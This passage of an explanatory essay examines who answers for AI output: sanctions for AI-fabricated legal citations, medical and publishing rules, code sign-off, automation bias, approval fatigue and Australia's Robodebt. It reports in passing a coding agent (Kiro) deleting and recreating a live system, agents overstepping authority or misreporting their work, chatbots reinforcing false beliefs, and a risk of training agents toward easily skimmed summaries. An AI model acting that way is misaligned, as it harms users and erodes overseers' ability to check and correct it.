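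If the penalty does fade, people will have less reason to hide their use of AI, which should make it easier to see who checks the AI's work. But familiarity may also weaken the anger that helps sustain a norm. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms about an imaginary case of discrimination in hiring. Employees who said they knew little about AI were about equally outraged whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated, while those who said they knew a lot were noticeably less outraged when it was an algorithm. The sample was small and the employees rated their own knowledge, so this is weak evidence. If it holds more widely, the programmers who are most comfortable with agents and best able to spot their mistakes may also be the least likely to get angry about those mistakes.

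## Professional rules that a named person answers for the work

A profession can punish carelessness even when nobody is angry about it. The medical and legal professions control who may practise, so doctors and lawyers can lose their licences. They sign their work, such as court filings and scan reports, so anyone who finds a mistake knows whom to ask about it. A court or regulator can then fine or suspend that person, or expel them from the profession.

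In the tipping-share model, naming a responsible person makes a violation easier to trace (a higher v), and the threat to that person's licence makes the consequences worse (a higher s). Neither reduces the work of checking. Law is the best field for seeing whether these two effects are enough, because courts publish lawyers' mistakes and a French researcher counts them.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

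Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The rule is decades older than ChatGPT and applies even if another person or an AI wrote the draft.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises the opinion as requiring lawyers to know the risks, verify what the tools produce and supervise their use. The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, which "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Managing lawyers must also set clear policies for their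 firms. The ABA cannot discipline lawyers, but state courts and bar authorities can, and their rules mostly follow the ABA's models.

Some courts want lawyers to state explicitly that they have checked their filings. Judges across the United States have issued more than 100 orders about AI, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to mandatory disclosure. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed a similar rule. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certificate but decided against it. Lawyers already had to check their citations, so a certificate is mostly a reminder, though signing one makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

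### From *Mata v. Avianca* to suspensions

The best-known breach came in 2023, in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The passenger's lawyers had a limited research subscription and asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with made-up quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

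Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a combined $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He applied the old rule about existing law, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He also punished the lawyers for vouching for the cases in sworn statements. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes this as the step that turned carelessness into deliberate misrepresentation.

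Two months before the penalty in *Mata*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. *Mata* became much better known, and the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Later judges have also looked closely at what lawyers do once someone finds the error. The table draws on Vaquill's account of the rulings.

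| Case | The lawyers' response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Defended the fake cases and supplied fake copies | $5,000, shared with the firm |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Knew of the problem, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims about the law that rested on them | $110,204 |
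| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was slow to accept responsibility | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Filed a correction that neither disclosed the AI nor apologised | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

In the last two cases, the judges wrote that candour would or might have led to a lighter penalty. The prospect of leniency partly offsets the stigma that makes people hide their use of AI, but only for lawyers whose mistakes have already been discovered.

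Penalties for lawyers who file AI errors vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The Law Society of Ontario, a professional regulator, won $31,150 in costs from a lawyer who used invented citations. No Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more, according to an expert quoted in Law Times's *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

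Large penalties are unusual. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026. Only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. More than half recorded neither. Some of those entries may be incomplete, but many of the rulings were only warnings.

### An English ruling aimed at the people in charge

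In England, Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court for failing to house him while it reviewed his claim to be in priority need. The written case that his barrister signed relied on five authorities that did not exist. It also stated that the law "requires" a council to provide housing during such a review, but the Housing Act uses the word "may". The barrister was still in the final stage of training, according to 11KBW (2025). 11KBW is the chambers of the barrister who represented the law centre that had instructed her.

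Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, cut their fees, and had the judgment sent to both their regulators, Legal Futures reported in *Judge condemns lawyers who produced "fake citations" to court*. Two senior judges, Sharp and Johnson (2025), then considered whether to take further action. They held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they answer for the work of a trainee.

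The judges also set out the available punishments. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison. In the worst cases, deliberately putting false material before a court is a crime with a maximum sentence of life. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that Sharp and Johnson wrote that a public reprimand would rarely be enough by itself, but did not start contempt proceedings against the lawyers in the two cases.

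The more original part of the ruling concerns the lawyers' superiors. Regulators and the Bar Council had been publishing warnings about AI since 2023. Because there was already "no shortage" of guidance, Sharp and Johnson told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure that everyone under them understood their duties. In future hearings, judges would ask whether they had done so. A head of chambers decides how much training and supervision a trainee gets.

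The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In November a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of confirmed and suspected UK cases reached 100 in late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

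### When the judge signs the error

Judges sign their orders too, usually after a clerk or intern has helped to draft them. By April 2026 one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents of invented citations, and 16 of the people responsible were judges, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*

Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The judges tightened their procedures, but a lawyer who filed the same text could have expected a fine.

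Judges are a weak point in the system because, unlike the lawyers who answer to them, they answer mainly to an appeal court. A party who finds an invented case in an order has to tell the judge who signed it, often while that judge is still deciding the rest of the dispute.

### Whether penalties have reduced the rate

Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

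A running total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more useful. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

Part of this fall may not be real, because cases reach the database late. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November but included only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older cases. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too, but a drop from 376 to about 200 seems too large for late additions to explain completely.

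Meanwhile, AI use has grown. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI, but if that number grew by, say, 10% over the same period, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by 26%.

Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models rather than to penalties, but the evidence on models is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations and the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.2%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.6%. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones,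 which makes checking harder. The newest models tested were from late 2025, so the experiment does not show whether 2026 models are responsible for the decline.

The record before 2026 gives little reason to trust in penalties alone. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The early figures are probably too low, because nobody was compiling the database then. But all 568 cases from 2025 and 2026 came after one of the profession's most widely publicised recent embarrassments.

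People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, so comparing them with lawyers might help isolate the effect of professional discipline. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the US entries, and Liu and colleagues report that their share has risen every year. That would happen if the threat of discipline were restraining lawyers, but it would also happen if more people who cannot afford a lawyer were turning to chatbots, which seems at least as likely.

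Modest fines may do little to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose checking a filing takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. If the only penalty is the median fine of $3,000, checking is financially worthwhile only when the chance of a penalty is above 30%. If the lawyer also faces a suspension that would cost $60,000 in lost work, that threshold falls to about 1.4%. Embarrassment is a further deterrent. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such a mistake, even if the client wins.

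Courts could also make it cheaper to check whether a case exists. One Canadian tribunal remarked that this takes only a simple search of CanLII, a free public database of Canadian judgments. Liu and colleagues found that free collections in the United States have gaps and often lack the official page numbers, which are mostly available through expensive commercial services.

Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch. According to Demir, in 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October, someone had cited a real case for something it does not support. Finding that kind of error requires reading the case, because a search for its name would show only that it exists. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware in November 2026, a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. *Fake Law Doesn't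 Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the ruling and notes that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee.

### Medicine: the doctor answers for following the AI or overruling it

The federation of US state medical boards, which license doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI system's recommendation. This resembles the lawyer's duty, but doctors often can't check an AI's output as easily as lawyers can look up a case in a database. For example, it may take months to learn whether a shadow on a scan is cancer.

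When a patient sues, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor was careless. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that an AI system had missed it too, others that the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed, and others that there was no AI.

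In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. About half did so when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, which was not clearly different from the share when no AI was used. Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, at least in this case.

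Radiologists therefore seem to gain little legal protection when an AI agrees with them, and to take a serious risk when they overrule one. The cautious course is to follow up everything the AI flags, even findings they think are harmless. The report would still carry the radiologist's name, but fear of a lawsuit would have shifted part of the decision to the AI. The study did not include a case where a false alarm led to a harmful, unnecessary biopsy, so it shows only the pressure to follow up, not any pressure against it.

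An earlier experiment found a similar incentive to follow AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard treatment, they judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together.

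### Research publishing: only people can be authors

Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which do not allow a chatbot to be an author. The committee reasons that a chatbot cannot be responsible for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. The human authors must take that responsibility for the whole paper, including anything an AI wrote.

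Researchers face more limited penalties than lawyers, because they don't need a licence to do research. A journal can reject or retract a paper, and an employer may investigate its authors. Some conferences are stricter. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, announced in late 2025 that authors who submit papers with invented references violate its code of ethics, and that it rejects such papers without review.

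Few authors get caught, though. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a cautious estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The total is not comparable with Charlotin's, which counts court decisions rather than single references found by an automated audit. But Yin's estimate gives some idea of how many errors can get through when everyone knows the authors' names but hardly anyone looks up their references.

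In court, opposing lawyers can help their client by exposing a fake case, but readers of a paper usually have no such reason to check its references. Yin also found that invented references were especially common among small teams and early-career researchers. Small teams have fewer people to check the work, and a retraction could damage an early-career researcher more than a professor.

### Software: the sign-off

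Programmers need no professional licence, so an open-source project has to rely on its power to refuse their work. The Linux kernel's rule that only humans may sign off a contribution builds on a much older promise, the Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors who add the "Signed-off-by" line certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works, but the kernel's AI rules add a duty to review AI-generated code.

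The Linux kernel's maintainers can effectively expel people. In 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed patches to study whether reviewers would notice. The ban hurt the university's computer scientists because they had reputations to protect, unlike MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator.

Companies can require their own staff to get sign-off. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying an engineer had broader access rights than intended. It said it had since made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

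Amazon's peer review rule gives a second person the chance to stop a bad change, so it does more than assign blame. But it also makes two engineers answerable for what an agent does with permissions that the company's systems allowed. Narrower permissions would protect the service even when both engineers are in a hurry.

### Where a signature only moves the blame

Of the four fields, law probably has the strongest version of the rule. Anyone with access to the right database can confirm that a cited case does not exist, and an opponent has good reason to check. The court can act against the lawyer directly, and the rest of the profession can read about it in the published judgment. The kernel has some of these advantages, because its code and discussions are public and other developers depend on the code working. Medical errors are harder to recognise, and in publishing often nobody has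 a reason to look for errors.

A signature is a much weaker safeguard when the person signing had no real chance to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. One was local counsel, a lawyer brought in because they could practise in that court, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two only.

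If the judge had considered only whose names were on the brief, local counsel might have become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little time to catch. But treating this lawyer more leniently also carries a risk, because firms could learn to send briefs late and use the lack of time as an excuse. The finding of misconduct against all three reduces that risk somewhat, because it means that even a lawyer who gets a lighter outcome for lack of time still has a duty to check.

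In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, according to Brinsa. It seems reasonable to be more lenient with firms that train their staff, but a policy and a training course cost much less than giving lawyers enough time to read the cases they cite. If courts accept a policy and training as proof of good management, a firm can keep rewarding speed and leave the lawyer who signs the filing to pay the fine.

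Sharp and Johnson's approach is more promising, because judges who ask what a head of chambers did to prevent an error can also ask how long the trainee had to prepare the document. A hospital could record how many AI-assisted scans a radiologist had to read in a shift, and a software company could record how many changes each engineer approved in a day. Those figures would show when nobody could have read carefully, though not whether anyone did.

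## Whether the person who signs off is really checking

A programmer can check a coding agent's work and still miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw coding agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

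This is awkward for a norm of reading agents' code, because a team could enforce its rule perfectly and still let the defects through.

Governments have relied on human checking too. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), Green argued that the policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies may even do harm, because a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe. Green was writing before ChatGPT, and researchers have since tested how well people check chatbots and agents.

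### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied it with seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

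In the first study, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

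Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 80% of the time. That figure overstates its influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer unaided. A better measure is the comparison with people working alone, who did 14 percentage points better on those questions than participants with access to the chatbot. Since participants opened the chat on only 53% of those questions, the effect among those who did was probably nearer 27 points.

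Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. On these figures, even with surrender, people with the chatbot would do better overall as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But a team appoints a reviewer for the cases where the machine is wrong, which are the cases where surrender does harm.

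Clinicians also follow bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, cut their accuracy by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not clearly smaller than the drop without that information.

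### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. That alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless, such as running a test. But when approving is almost always the right choice, people have little reason to read the next request closely.

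Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

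People can step in only if they notice that something is wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways in which agents depart from what people wanted, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions and don't test what people catch, but they suggest that experienced users don't expect watching an agent to protect them from the worst failures.

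### Lack of time or authority

Shaw and Nave ran another study in which some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among people working without AI, accuracy was 33% with the time limit and 47% with no limit. The limit didn't make people clearly more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong, but it made them worse at correcting it. In the pooled data from all the studies, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one only 6% of the time and with a different wrong one 14% of the time. A hurried reviewer may sense that a change is bad and still fail to fix it.

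A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the power to refuse. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement in automated decisions (quoted in Crick). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, added that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

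Suppose a benefits office requires caseworkers to write a page of justification whenever they depart from an algorithm's recommendation, but nothing when they agree. They have the authority to refuse, but each refusal takes them half an hour. The office would have a human decision on record in every case, and people could mistake a high rate of agreement for evidence that the algorithm works well.

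The committee also objected that large technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that it made no commitments by the deadline.

### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the work that required it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The machine handles the routine cases that used to keep the operator in practice and leaves the rare, difficult ones to the operator.

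The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out such growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors.

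Differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to a prompt and searched less carefully without one. That habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but equally bad for the patients examined in the meantime.

People may not notice that they are losing a skill. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent time in 2025 with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most felt that AI had made them more capable, though some worried about what it was doing to their minds. One man caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. Serious errors rarely changed how people used AI. One business owner kept using her chatbot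 even after it failed, ten hours before a meeting with investors, to deliver the presentation it had said it would make.

### Handing over personal judgement

People also use AI for decisions that nobody else reviews. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

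It's rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user. They had AI models rate each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a severe case, an AI might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might trust only the AI's ethical guidance. In a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four steps.

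Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% about health, and under 1% about software. The scale treats help with technical tasks as harmless, so the low figure for software doesn't mean that programmers check their agents' work.

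Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

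In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those that posed a moderate or severe risk to the user received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. People can regret a message once they see the reply, but a false belief still feels true to the person who holds it, so user ratings are a poor way to detect false beliefs.

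### Whether agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of agents must pursue their own goals while supervising a system that produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. The longer they do this, the more attention and skill they lose, so they get worse at supervising as agents take on more of the work.

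They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training on their approvals could teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users would check even less. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* make this plausible. But Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model developers use in training to predict which responses people will prefer. Selecting the responses it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

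Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures give the objection some support, since experienced users interrupted their agent more often. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but doubt that they will solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that people are running out of. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study got little benefit from the explanations they were given.

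This position paper offers no experiment of its own. The evidence for each problem is stronger than the evidence that the problems reinforce one another.

### What helps

Shaw and Nave tested one remedy in their third study. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Correct answers | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
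|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With the chatbot, when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With the chatbot, when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received the reward and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. This is a large improvement, but they still did 19 points worse than working alone when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 12 points worse for people without the reward and feedback. The study can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Immediate feedback is also rare at work, where a bug may take months to appear.

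Reviewers can also form their own view before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist could record a finding before looking at the AI's, and a programmer could write down what a fix should change before opening the agent's version. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see an answer first tend to stick to it. Working this way takes longer, and they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

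If agents asked for fewer approvals, people could give each one more attention. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was about to email a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale), an action that others would see and nobody could undo. They were less worried about having it identify which version of an assignment to submit, where the stakes were higher but they could check the result. The study was small, but it suggests that a sensible rule would let an agent run tests freely and make it ask before it sends, publishes, pays for or deletes anything.

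A team can plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", to find out whether its reviewers are reading the changes they approve. Suppose a team hides four obvious faults among a month's changes and removes the faults before release. A programmer who approves half the changes unread has a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four. Planting errors raises v, the chance in the tipping-share model that someone notices a skipped review. Reviewers should agree to the tests beforehand, because University of Minnesota researchers lost the Linux kernel developers' trust by testing them without asking. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

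Reviewers need protected time as well. If a careful reading takes 15 minutes and each programmer has two hours a day for reviews, a team of 20 can properly read 160 changes a day. When its agents produce 400, the team can slow them down, hire more reviewers or decide openly which changes nobody will read. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, and dropping targets that reward output volume.

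Aviation has the longest experience of keeping people in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. For programmers, the equivalent practice would be finding the cause of a bug without an agent, more than typing code by hand.

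Airlines also had to teach crews to challenge one another. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The jet ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to the crew's warnings about fuel, and that the crew had not been forceful enough in giving them. Airlines then began training captains to invite challenges and junior officers to speak up. Flying has become much safer since, but for many reasons, so the effect of this training is hard to isolate.

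In other workplaces, AI could weaken the habit of consulting colleagues, which matters because a second reviewer can help only if the first is willing to ask. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that confident AI output may discourage professionals from asking one another for advice, and that flattering chatbots may make them less willing to hear criticism.

Permission to refuse may also have little effect. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and circle round if the approach is unstable, and many promise not to punish them for doing so. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others ended in safe landings, which probably made it easier to continue the next time. Software reviewers may likewise keep approving changes they haven't read if most of those changes work, so a team should look at how often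 its reviewers refuse a change and how their managers react when they do.

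## Human responsibility in government and war

People who distrust a tax office's AI can't switch to another tax office, the way patients can sometimes switch hospitals. Governments can also demand money from people who owe nothing, and armies can kill people. Those harmed usually have less power to object than a customer or colleague does.

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. The system divided that total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

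Suppose someone claims benefits for half a year while earning nothing, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. By this arithmetic, they were earning A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits and now owe money, although everything they told the agency was true.

Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, for example by contacting employers. Under the new system, the agency wrote to claimants and left them to prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips several years old. The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

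Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be a lawful basis for a debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that it was not. The agency did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants never heard of it. In a report that April, the ombudsman asked for clearer letters and fairer procedures but did not resolve whether averaging was lawful. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency dropped the debt before a judge could rule on it.

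Dropping the debts of people who fought back cost the government little and kept everyone else from learning about the problem. In the tipping-share model, this kept v low because each claimant saw only one mistake. This practice ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that her debt was unlawful. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

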